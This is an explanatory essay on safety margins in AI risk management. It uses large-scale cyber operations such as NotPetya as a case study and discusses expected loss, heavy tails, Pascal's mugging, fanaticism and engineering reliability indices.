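# Safety margins in AI risk management: planning for unlikely but severe harms such as large-scale cyber operations

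## What makes a harm rare but severe, and why cyber operations are the test case

A safety margin is the gap a decision-maker keeps between the risk they have estimated and the risk they would refuse to accept, in case the estimate is wrong. Engineers have long designed bridges for heavier loads than they expect them to carry. AI companies and regulators now face a comparable choice about the most capable AI models, which might help someone cause a disaster. Most such disasters are improbable in any given year, but they would be very large, and so few have happened that nobody can estimate their probability well. People disagree about how much margin to leave for these harms and what to give up for it. Large-scale cyber operations, meaning computer attacks that damage many organisations or a critical service at once, are a useful test case because there is some historical record, though a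 thin one, and attackers already use AI for parts of the work.

### Risk, severity and expected loss

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* text. Risk analysts also use the word this way, although in everyday speech a risky activity is one that will probably go wrong. Under the Act's definition, an improbable harm can be a high risk if it is severe enough.

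The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. The expected loss from a hazard is the probability of each possible outcome times the size of the loss it would bring, summed over the outcomes:

expected loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

Suppose one hazard has a 50% chance of causing a $20 million loss this year, and another has a 0.01% chance of causing a $100 billion loss. Both have an expected loss of $10 million (0.5 × $20 million and 0.0001 × $100 billion). Someone who cared only about expected loss would pay up to $10 million a year to eliminate either one.

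Hardly anyone behaves like that, and an insurer's position helps to explain why. An insurer that covers a thousand separate hazards of the 50% kind can expect to pay out about $10 billion a year, and the total will typically differ from that by only about 3%, because unexpected losses on some hazards are offset by fewer losses on others. A single 0.01% hazard has no others to offset it. At $10 million a year, the insurer would need 10,000 years of premiums to cover one payout. If the event came in the tenth year, the insurer would hold $100 million and owe $100 billion, and most of the loss would fall on people who had never agreed to bear it.

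It is also hard to estimate the rarer hazard's probability from experience. If its true probability is 0.01% a year, the chance of thirty years without an event is 99.7%. If the probability is ten times higher, the chance is still 97%. We can hardly distinguish the two probabilities from thirty years without an event, yet the expected loss is $10 million at the lower probability and $100 million at the higher.

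Insurers treat the two kinds of loss differently. *Cyber Insurance* (2022), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that insurers generally stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, because the possible losses were too high for the premiums they could charge. Congress responded with a scheme in which the government repays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible. Neither the government nor insurers pay for insured losses beyond $100 billion in a year. Similarly, insurers cover data breaches and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), but they have been excluding losses from cyber warfare and infrastructure outages. The government scheme may not cover these losses, because an attack must be violent or coercive to count as terrorism.

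Insurers give the rarer loss more weight than its expected value largely because they have to stay solvent. That does not settle whether a government or an AI company, deciding on behalf of everyone who might be harmed, should do the same.

### How a large cyber operation unfolds

Security specialists describe an attack as a "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker must complete. Published versions differ in detail, but four stages are enough here.

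The attacker first needs a flaw, a mistake in software that lets an outsider make a computer do something its owner did not intend. When a software maker learns of a flaw, it normally issues a patch, an update that fixes it. Attackers can still use the flaw against anyone who has not installed the patch, which is often many people. GAO notes that operators of industrial equipment frequently have to take a system offline to update it. An electricity company may put that off because the system has to keep running. A zero-day flaw is one the maker does not yet know about, and so has had zero days to fix. No patch exists, so even an organisation that installs every update promptly is exposed.

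Next the attacker gets in by using the flaw, logging in with a stolen password, or tampering with software that the victim already trusts. In the third stage, the attacker collects more passwords from the first machine and moves to other machines on the network. Some malicious programs do this automatically. In the last stage, the attacker erases, locks or steals data, or stops machinery.

Most attacks hurt one organisation, but a much larger one is possible because many organisations run the same software. A flaw in one version of a popular operating system is present on every machine that runs it, and a corrupted update from a software supplier goes out to all of its customers. The attacker does the hard work once and can then reach more victims with little extra effort. The insurer's calculation also fails here, because it depends on hazards being separate, and a thousand companies with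 the same flaw can all be hit on the same afternoon.

### NotPetya

The best-documented example began on 27 June 2017, when a program later known as NotPetya started disabling computers across Ukraine. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, attributes it to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and describes its purpose as paralysing Ukrainian banks, firms and government. US prosecutors later charged six GRU officers over this and other attacks (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*, 2020).

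The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used for their taxes. They planted a backdoor in it, and a routine central update carried the malware to the program's users. NotPetya spread using two existing tools. One was EternalBlue, which Crosignani and colleagues trace to the US National Security Agency and which a hacking group had leaked that April. The other was Mimikatz, which pulls administrators' passwords out of a computer's memory. NotPetya then encrypted the machine and displayed a ransom demand as a disguise. Paying could not help because the attackers had no system for tracking the decryption codes.

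NotPetya used EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, so it was not a zero-day attack. One unpatched computer was enough to let the malware into a network, and it could use the passwords it found there to spread to patched computers, so a firm that had updated almost all of its machines could still lose them.

About 80% of the affected systems were in Ukraine, according to *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in the legal database of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Damage elsewhere came largely through multinational companies with Ukrainian subsidiaries. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days and lost about $300 million. The drug maker Merck lost about $670 million and could not fill orders for some vaccines. A Pennsylvania hospital group went about a week without the computer systems it used for surgery, radiology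 and cardiology. The advertising firm WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully integrated its systems.

Crosignani and colleagues also followed the losses down the supply chain. The eight listed companies they identified as direct victims reported about $1.8 billion in total costs. Those companies' customers, who had no malware on their own machines, lost an estimated $7.3 billion, about four times as much. The harm was concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers.

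The usual figure for the total is the White House's $10 billion. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, a survey of the costs of past cyber catastrophes, judges it the most credible available and converts it to $13 billion in 2025 dollars. He sets aside as outliers a low estimate of $3 billion and a high one of $57 billion, both from the same source. S&P Global (2025) put the insurers' share alone at more than $3 billion, which makes the low figure hard to believe. Economists, prosecutors and insurers have all examined this attack without producing an agreed figure, and the cost of a future attack must be even harder to estimate.

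NotPetya's rank among the costliest cyberattacks is also uncertain. Crosignani and colleagues call it the most damaging in history, but Johansmeyer lists nine earlier events that cost more after adjusting for inflation. The two largest are the SoBig worm of 2003 and the MyDoom worm of 2004, at about $73 billion each. Those two figures rely heavily on a consultancy that published no method and that critics accused of exaggerating, so they deserve less trust than the NotPetya estimate.

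### What AI models change

A military agency carried out the NotPetya attack with skilled staff and a leaked government tool. Much of the concern about AI is that fewer attackers would need such advantages. A capable model can explain a technique, write and correct the code, and suggest what to try when an attempt fails, so a person with little training can attempt what used to take a specialist. Researchers call this "uplift". AI also speeds up the work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that a forgotten access key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years, can now be found in minutes. AI can also multiply the number of simultaneous attacks, because software agents run day and night against many targets, while a human team has to choose among them. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile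 groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them work at a larger scale.

All of these abilities are dual-use, because a model that finds a flaw can help an attacker exploit it or a defender fix it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. By autumn 2026 the effect had reached everyday software. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in one month.

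It is unsettled whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Defenders can search their own code and fix flaws before anyone else finds them, but an attacker needs only one important flaw that they missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the balance between offence and defence as an open question and notes that it can shift unpredictably. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a less neutral view of the near term from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, who thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. NotPetya spread even though a patch existed, which suggests that finding flaws faster protects people only as fast as they install the fixes.

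### Common attacks and the catastrophic one

AI-assisted attacks are no longer rare. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in them across several sectors since September. But the agency also said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, that their tools were easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

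Attacks of this sort are frequent and mostly moderate in cost. In 2021 the FBI recorded about 26,000 incidents of the four most common types in the United States, with an average reported loss of about $100,000. Many victims never report, so the true total is higher. NotPetya cost $10 billion, as much as 100,000 of those average incidents. Johansmeyer finds only 24 events since 1998 that hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. In published scenarios of catastrophes that have not yet happened, losses range from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion per event, according to a 2020 government review cited by Dan Garcia-Diaz of GAO.

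The two kinds of attack require different evidence. Police and insurers can count common attacks, see whether the number is rising, and adjust. But a rise is weak evidence that a catastrophe has become more likely, since thousands of break-ins through old, preventable weaknesses do not show that anyone can bring down a power grid. A low count would not be reassuring either, for the same reason that thirty quiet years are not. Safety margins matter most for catastrophic attacks because there are so few to count.

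The line between them is not always clear, though. An attack can spread further than its makers planned, as when NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but hit companies around the world. Many small attacks might also add up to severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of leading AI developers, leaves open how to compare a model that helps many novices with one that helps a single group mount one very large attack.

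Developers address catastrophic harms mainly through frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most advanced models. A framework usually sets capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards. Most cyber thresholds concern models that could help unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, or that could run a whole attack without a human.

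## Whether a small probability is a reason to ignore a severe harm

A low probability does not by itself justify ignoring a severe harm. The argument for this starts from the premise that a possible loss should count in proportion to its probability, however low that is. Some losses are so large that they still matter after this scaling down, and people usually run the same risk many times. Given the first premise, either large stakes or repetition is enough to support the conclusion. This is the case for a company spending money, under a frontier safety framework, to guard against attacks that will probably not happen this year. It is also a response to a sceptic who says that everybody ignores small chances, and that an organisation that worried about every conceivable disaster would have no time for anything else. The argument does not depend on the precautionary principle, the rule that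 lack of scientific certainty does not by itself justify failing to guard against a serious harm.

### Parfit's reactor

The philosopher Parfit (1984) gave the best-known version of the argument in *Reasons and Persons*, which lists ignoring small chances among five common mistakes in moral arithmetic. His first example was voting in a national election, which some writers had said nobody can justify by its consequences because one vote almost never changes the result. Parfit took an estimate that a vote in a large, closely fought American state has a one in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. There were then about 200 million Americans. If the better candidate would bring them an average benefit of b each, the expected benefit of the vote is 200 million × b ÷ 100 million, or 2b. Someone who cares about all Americans equally therefore has reason to vote if 2b is greater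 than the burden of voting.

Parfit's next example was about killing people by accident. He allowed that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. But he thought a nuclear engineer who gave no thought to a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people would be making a serious mistake, and he expected most people to agree. The engineer's risk amounts to one expected death, a million times more than the risk of killing a single person.

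*Correspondence* (Parfit, 1981), a letter to a philosophy journal, had stopped there. In the book, Parfit also considered risks that are repeated. Suppose engineers ignored every chance of one in a million or less, and a reactor had many components, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically. Parfit did not say how many components, but a hundred reactors with a thousand such components each would run the risk 100,000 times a day, or a million times in ten days. The chance of at least one catastrophe in those ten days would be 63%.

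Parfit concluded that when the stakes are very high, "no chance, however small, should be ignored", which is a stronger claim than the reactor example supports. The example shows that one in a million is too high a cut-off when a million lives are at stake, or when people take the chance a million times. It doesn't show whether a far lower cut-off would be acceptable.

Our instincts about small chances are not much help in deciding whether to ignore a severe harm because it is unlikely. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) cites experiments in which people treated a 1% chance as if it were zero. In one, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

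### What repetition does to a small chance

If a catastrophe has the same probability p every year, and the years are independent, then

chance of at least one in n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each year is independent, a harm with a 1% chance of occurring each year has a 26% chance of occurring at least once in thirty years (1 − 0.99^30) and a 63% chance over a century. Repetition does not make every small risk large, since a yearly chance of 0.01% grows to only 0.3% over thirty years.

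The chance of an attack over many years depends heavily on whether the years are independent. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that attackers cannot bring down a power grid, and a 10% chance that they can and will succeed in one year out of ten. The probability for any single year is still 1%, but the chance of at least one attack in thirty years is 9.6%, compared with 26% if the years were independent. The expected number of attacks is 0.3 in both cases, but here it comes entirely from the 10% chance that attackers are capable, in which case about three attacks are expected. Anyone who extrapolates a yearly probability over decades should therefore check whether it reflects luck that varies from year to year or ignorance about a fact that stays the same.

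Even if each attempt at a very large attack is unlikely to succeed, many attempts can add up to a substantial yearly risk. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 100,000 independent attempts a year give a yearly chance of 9.5%. AI agents that can work against many targets at once could raise the number of attempts without making any single attempt more likely to succeed. However, the attempts may not be independent, since a defence that stops one may stop all similar ones.

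### Heavy tails

Large stakes matter most when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses are rare but make up much of the total expected loss. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so one billionaire can own more than everyone else in a room combined. Adult height is not, so adding the tallest person in a city to a crowd barely changes the crowd's average height. The economist Weitzman argued in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* that anyone analysing financial or climate catastrophes should consider heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto as well as the bell curve.

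A Pareto distribution has a minimum loss m and an exponent α. For any loss x above the minimum,

probability that a loss exceeds x = (m ÷ x)^α

If α is greater than 1, the average loss is finite, and

average loss = α × m ÷ (α − 1)

share of expected loss from losses above x = (m ÷ x)^(α − 1)

A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. If the minimum loss is $1 million and the threshold is $10 billion, about what NotPetya cost, m ÷ x is one in 10,000.

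| | Exponent 1.1 | Exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $1.9 million | $1.6 million |
| Average loss | $11 million | $3 million |
| Losses above $10 billion | 4 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Their share of expected loss | 40% | 1% |

With an exponent of 1.1, losses ten times as large are about 12.6 times as rare. The larger size nearly offsets the rarity, so each tenfold increase in size adds about four-fifths as much expected loss as the one before. With an exponent of 1.5, losses ten times as large are about 32 times as rare, and each tenfold increase adds only about a third as much as the one before.

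The typical incident looks almost the same in both columns, so it is hard to learn from experience which exponent is right. An analyst who had recorded a thousand losses from the heavier distribution would have a 96% chance of having seen none above $10 billion, even though such losses make up 40% of the expected loss. An exponent estimated from only two dozen large losses would have a standard error between 0.2 and 0.3, so the analyst could hardly tell 1.1 from 1.5.

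The 40% figure also assumes that losses have no upper limit, but real losses do. With an exponent of 1.1, a quarter of the expected loss comes from events above $1 trillion. If we cap losses at $1 trillion, counting every larger loss as exactly that amount, the share from losses above $10 billion falls from 40% to about 22%. That is still a large share for 4 cases in 100,000. Whether cyber losses are in fact heavy-tailed is an empirical question that we can't settle with these formulas.

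### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The exponent in the table is known. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, found that when people have to learn the shape of the distribution from limited evidence, their uncertainty makes the tail heavier.

For example, suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, and an analyst knows the average but estimates the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) from four past events. If the estimate were exactly right, the chance of an outcome more than four estimated standard deviations above the average would be about 3 in 100,000. But the true standard deviation may be larger than the estimate. Allowing for this with Student's t-distribution raises the chance to about 8 in 1,000, which is about 250 times higher. With thirty past events, the same adjustment still makes the chance about six times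 higher.

Weitzman combined this with strong risk aversion. Suppose each further unit of severity halves what people have left to live on, and each halving makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. In the four-event case, the probability falls by only about 37% between ten units of severity and eleven, so the probability multiplied by the value of a dollar rises about two and a half times. This product keeps rising at every later step, so the sum over all possible outcomes is infinite. With an ordinary bell curve, the probability would fall more than 30,000-fold between ten units and eleven, and the sum would stay finite. Weitzman called his result the "dismal theorem" because standard cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer when the expected harm is infinite. If two hazards both have infinite expected harm, for example, we cannot use the calculation to choose which one to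 work on.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distribution, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. In another paper, he describes these conditions as heavy tails together with strong risk aversion.

Nordhaus's reply seems right for most of the cyber catastrophes whose losses people have tried to estimate. A loss of $1 trillion, the top of the range in the 2020 government review, would be around 1% of annual world output. Even a loss several times larger would leave most people's incomes far from zero, and the infinity in Weitzman's theorem comes entirely from outcomes in which almost nothing is left. An attack that cut off power and food across a continent for months might be closer to those conditions. Weitzman's point about estimation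 does not depend on the infinity, though. When there are few past events, an analyst who treats the best-fitting curve as exact will usually understate the chance of an extreme loss.

### Irreversibility and risk aversion

Two further reasons to take severe harms seriously do not depend on the tail of the distribution. One is that some decisions cannot be undone. Suppose a company is considering publishing a model's files, after which anyone can keep a copy. Publishing has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of $10 million, and a 10% chance of causing $50 million of damage. The expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or $4 million. Now suppose a year of testing would cost $1 million and reveal whether the model was safe. The company could then publish only if it was, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 − 1, or $8 million. It should therefore wait, even though publishing now has a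 positive expected value.

The answer changes if the company can keep the model on its own computers and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. If that would limit the damage to $5 million, releasing now is worth 0.9 × $10 million − 0.1 × $5 million, or $8.5 million, and the company does better not to wait. Irreversibility matters here because it prevents the company from acting on what it learns later. That is a reason to wait only if the year of testing would teach the company something.

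The other reason is risk aversion, which economists usually explain by saying that each further dollar of loss hurts more than the one before. Under logarithmic utility, a common version of this assumption, a family facing a 1% chance of losing 90% of its wealth would pay up to 2.3% of that wealth to remove the risk, although the expected loss is only 0.9%. A country facing a 1% chance of losing 1% of its income would pay hardly more than the expected loss. So an insurer's fear of bankruptcy does not apply directly to a government that can spread a loss across millions of taxpayers. It applies better when the government cannot or does not spread the loss. NotPetya's costs, for example, fell heavily on particular firms, including customers that had few other suppliers.

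The philosopher Lara Buchak has a different account, which *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) calls the best-defended alternative to standard expected utility theory. On her view, people can care about risk itself, apart from how much each dollar matters to them. Her theory applies a "risk function" r to probabilities. If a gamble has probability p of a loss and otherwise changes nothing, the loss gets a weight of 1 − r(1 − p) instead of p. If r squares its input, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. Someone with this attitude would pay up to $1.99 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100, while a risk-neutral person would pay up to $1.

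With that function the weight is never more than twice the probability, so a one-in-a-million chance counts as at most two in a million. Other functions would give a larger multiple. Wilkinson also cites a well-known objection by the philosopher Ray Briggs that people who use such a theory can choose differently when they take several decisions separately than when they set one policy for all of them. A company that assesses each model release on its own could have this problem, since its decisions might add up to a policy it would have rejected.

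### Pascal's mugging

If no chance is too small to count and stakes can grow without limit, Parfit's reasoning leads to some very strange conclusions. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this with a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, for his wallet, and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of that at one in a thousand, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents instead. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts that the man has that much money and so thinks the larger promise much less likely to be kept.

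The mugger then says that he has magical powers and can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers and will keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion (10^−16). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days, which makes the expected return 10^18 × 10^−16, or 100 days. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

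Pascal's response to the offer of money suggests one solution, which is to assign lower probabilities to larger promises. If he had thought that making a promise a hundred times larger always made it more than a hundred times less credible, the mugger could not have won by raising the offer. He lost because he gave the same probability to every promise the mugger might make. But it is not obvious that credibility must always fall that fast. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour has the mugger ask only for a pint of beer, and replaces the magic with plausible claims about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it.

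An advocate for more spending on AI safety could use the same method by naming a large enough catastrophe, pointing out that nobody can prove it impossible, and concluding that almost any expense is justified. A good argument for taking rare harms seriously should not also support that conclusion.

### Rules for ignoring tiny probabilities

An old response is to treat every outcome below some fixed probability as impossible. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested such a rule in 1714. In his 1777 essay on moral arithmetic, the naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000. He calculated that this was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of the rule more recently.

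As Wilkinson presents it, Smith's argument starts from the premise that every sensible theory lets us ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero. But nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any usable rule must allow a small margin of error, and we may then ignore outcomes whose probability is within that margin of zero. Wilkinson objects that this new rule needs a margin of error too. If we may ignore anything below some small probability ε, then by the same reasoning we may ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and so on until we may ignore everything. Smith prefers a threshold that can vary between decisions and may always be lower than the probability of the least likely outcome under consideration, so it does not stop Pascal from handing over his wallet.

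People often defend maximising expected value by saying that gains and losses average out over many decisions. Monton objects that we only live once, and that one life is too short for bets at odds of one in 10 quadrillion to average out, so Monton sees no reason to take them. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has some force when a person's own life is at stake. He thinks it has much less in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on a vast number of decisions by different people, and across enough decisions some long shots succeed. Governments facing a catastrophe may also never see the good and bad years average out. That could be a reason to give unlikely catastrophes less weight, but a country that cannot recover from a loss has even more reason to avoid it.

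The most damaging objection to these rules is that anyone can divide one risk into many small ones. Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack. If we distinguish attacks by the day they begin and by which of a hundred widely used software products they exploit, there are 36,500 possible attacks. If they are equally likely, each has a probability of one in 3.65 million. Someone who ignores any probability below one in a million would ignore all of them, and therefore the whole 1% risk. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) examines this dependence on how we divide up the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas raise the same objection using the example of ten more years of life, which could be treated as a single outcome with a probability of one half, or as a huge number of slightly different lives, each too improbable to count.

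In a 2016 reply to Smith, Yoaav Isaacs objected that people who neglect small probabilities will accept a great deal of risk for very little reward. Suppose someone ignores any probability below one in a million, and can earn a dollar by pressing a button that has a one in two million chance of causing a disaster. They will press it. If they reason the same way each time, then after ten million presses they will have $10 million and a more than 99% chance of having caused the disaster.

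A defender can answer that people should add up related risks before applying the threshold. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives the example of car travel. A single trip may carry a one-in-a-million risk of death, but a lifetime of trips carries a risk of about one in a hundred, which makes it reasonable to wear a seatbelt. Adding up risks this way answers the button objection. But people still have to decide which risks belong together, and that choice can determine whether a hazard exceeds the threshold. The $100 billion hazard described earlier has a yearly probability of 0.01%, which is exactly Buffon's threshold. Over thirty years its probability is 0.3%, or thirty times the threshold.

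Beckstead and Thomas construct a better rule, which they call tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes of a choice from worst to best and ignores those at each end whose combined probability is below the threshold, except to break ties. Dividing up the risk no longer makes a difference, because the rule uses the total chance of an outcome at least that bad. But the rule is still very sensitive to which side of the threshold a risk falls on. If the threshold is one in a million, a chance of one death just above it matters more than a chance of a billion deaths just below it.

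Another drawback of the rule is that we would have to know how heavy the tail was before we could tell whether it was safe to ignore. Suppose we ignore the worst 4 losses in 100,000 in the Pareto distributions above. With an exponent of 1.5, this removes about 3% of the expected loss, which might be acceptable for the sake of simplicity, but with an exponent of 1.1 it removes 40%.

Cibinel (2023) argues that letting the threshold change with the circumstances also does not help, because any precise rule of this kind either recommends much the same long shots as before or produces circular preferences.

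Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a more modest reason for ignoring some possibilities. Just as a bathroom scale cannot register a grain of rice, we often cannot tell from the evidence whether a very unlikely outcome has a probability of 10^−12 or 10^−20, and it can then be reasonable to round down to zero. This works well against Pascal's mugger, who has offered almost no evidence. It is a weaker reason to dismiss a major cyberattack. We can learn little about the yearly probability of such an attack from thirty years without one, but we know from NotPetya that one program can spread around the world through shared software. When we know that a mechanism exists but have such coarse evidence about its probability, the true probability could easily be higher than our estimate, so rounding it to zero would be a mistake.

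### Fanaticism and the trilemma

If there is no good place to draw the line, perhaps we should not draw one. Philosophers call this position fanaticism. Wilkinson defines it as the view that, for any probability above zero and any modest benefit, there is some benefit so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the certainty of the modest one. Kosonen shows in *Expected Value Fanaticism* how maximising expected value leads to this view. Someone who maximises expected value would favour a charity with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people over one that is certain to save a single person, because the expected number saved is ten. For the same reason, they would favour a charity with a 10^−26 probability of saving 10^27 people, even though it will almost certainly save nobody.

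Wilkinson defends fanaticism by arguing that rejecting it is worse. One of his arguments concerns events that a decision cannot affect. It seems absurd that a choice between two charities today should depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Kosonen gives a simple version involving a distant planet, which can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose you can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 101. There is a 1% chance that the planet has no happy lives, and a 0.99% chance of each number from 1 to 100. Your gamble succeeds exactly when the planet has none.

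If you choose the certain life, the total number of lives in both places is 1 with a probability of 1%, and each number from 2 to 101 has a probability of 0.99%. If you gamble, the total is 101 with a probability of 1%, and each number from 1 to 100 has a probability of 0.99%. The only difference is that the gamble moves 0.01% of probability from a total of 1 to a total of 101, so the gamble is better overall. If the planet should make no difference to your choice, the gamble must also be better without the planet. The same construction works for any probability, however small, if the prize is large enough, which leads to the view called fanaticism.

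The argument is less secure than it looks because, as Kosonen points out, its two principles, that shifting probability to better outcomes is an improvement and that unaffected places are irrelevant, contradict each other once we allow gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. Fanaticism also has problems with such gambles. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected prize is infinite. A fanatic would trade any prize they won for another chance to play, even though every possible prize is finite.

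Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty is general. They imagine a devil who visits someone with one year left to live, and offers a 99.9% chance of ten years in exchange. He then offers a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower, then a thousand, and so on. Every trade looks good. After 50,000 of them the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years and less than one chance in 10^21 of collecting, and dies that night. Any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must do one of three things:

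- It can be reckless, and recommend giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one.
- It can be timid, and allow someone at some point to refuse any improvement, however large, because it comes with a slightly lower probability.
- It can give up transitivity, so that A may beat B, and B may beat C, without A beating C.

The same choice arises for harms. A reckless regulator would accept a certain disaster to avoid a minute chance of a sufficiently greater one. A timid regulator would, in some cases, choose a vastly worse disaster over a smaller one because the worse one was very slightly less likely. Timidity can seem prudent when it means refusing long shots at a large gain. With harms it amounts to gambling, and Beckstead and Thomas find it even less plausible there. Ignoring small chances of catastrophe is therefore not the cautious, unfanatical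 option it may appear to be.

Nobody has resolved the trilemma. Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* proposes a compromise that allows people to have no settled preference between the safe option and the long shot, so that rationality requires neither. That seems sensible as a response to Pascal's mugger, but it would not help a regulator who has to choose.

### How small is too small

Decisions about cyberattacks rarely depend on the answer. The paradoxes arise only when a benefit or harm can grow without limit to make up for a vanishing probability, and the damage from a cyberattack is limited. If we take $1 trillion as the loss, the expected loss soon becomes trivial as the probability falls.

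| Yearly probability | Chance over 30 years | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | $10 billion |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | $100 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.003% | $1 million |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | 3 in a quadrillion | one hundredth of a cent |

The last row uses the probability that Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger. At those odds, multiplying the probability by the harm already makes the risk negligible, so there is no need for a special rule to ignore it. Even for the death of everyone now alive, valued at $10 million a person, the expected loss would be about $8 a year. The paradoxes return only with a far larger stake, such as all the people who might live in the distant future, and concern about a trillion-dollar attack does not depend on such a stake.

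There is no exact point at which a probability becomes too small to reason about in the usual way. But a yearly chance of 0.01% is a trillion times larger than Pascal's figure, and engineers already design for chances of one in a million. A single safeguard may remove only a small part of the total risk, since other models and attackers would remain. If it lowered the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss by one in a million, it would be worth a modest $1 million a year before counting its costs, and accepting that calculation does not require fanaticism.

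All of this concerns how to act on a probability, and does not support any particular estimate of how likely a cyber catastrophe is. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises writers who argue that a claim deserves "even just a 1% chance" and then rely on the size of the stakes, without offering significant new evidence for the claim. The table shows how much the choice of probability matters. The expected loss from a trillion-dollar attack is $10 billion a year if its annual chance is 1%, but $1 million if the chance is one in a million. Two people who fully agree with Parfit could therefore still differ by a factor of 10,000 in their estimates of the expected loss.

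## What a safety margin is, and how it differs from precaution

A company or regulator may have to decide about an AI model while informed estimates of its danger still differ by a factor of 10,000. One response is to leave room for error, which engineers have the most practice doing. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, suggests that people have probably always built their houses and tools stronger than seemed necessary. He thinks numerical rules for this extra strength date only from the second half of the nineteenth century. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

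### Capacity minus load

If C is the load a structure can carry and D is the load it will have to carry, then

safety margin = C − D

safety factor = C ÷ D

A bridge that can carry 150 tonnes and has to carry 100 has a safety margin of 50 tonnes and a safety factor of 1.5. Bridge designers usually work with factors, while air traffic controllers use a margin when they keep aircraft a minimum distance apart.

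In practice both numbers are uncertain, because some steel is weaker than the rest and traffic varies. Engineers therefore give capacity and load an average (μ) and a standard deviation (σ) each. They then work out how many standard deviations separate the average margin from zero, the point of collapse. This is the reliability index:

β = (μC − μD) ÷ √(σC² + σD²)

If capacity and load are independent and both follow bell curves, the index fixes the chance of failure. Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026), a set of course notes, gives the conversion, which is the share of a bell curve lying more than β standard deviations below its average. Two bridges with the same safety factor can have very different indexes:

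| | Bridge A | Bridge B |
|---|---|---|
| Average capacity | 150 tonnes | 150 tonnes |
| Average load | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Safety factor | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation of capacity | 15 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of load | 20 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of the margin | 25 | 12.5 |
| Reliability index | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of failure | 2.3% | 3 in 100,000 |

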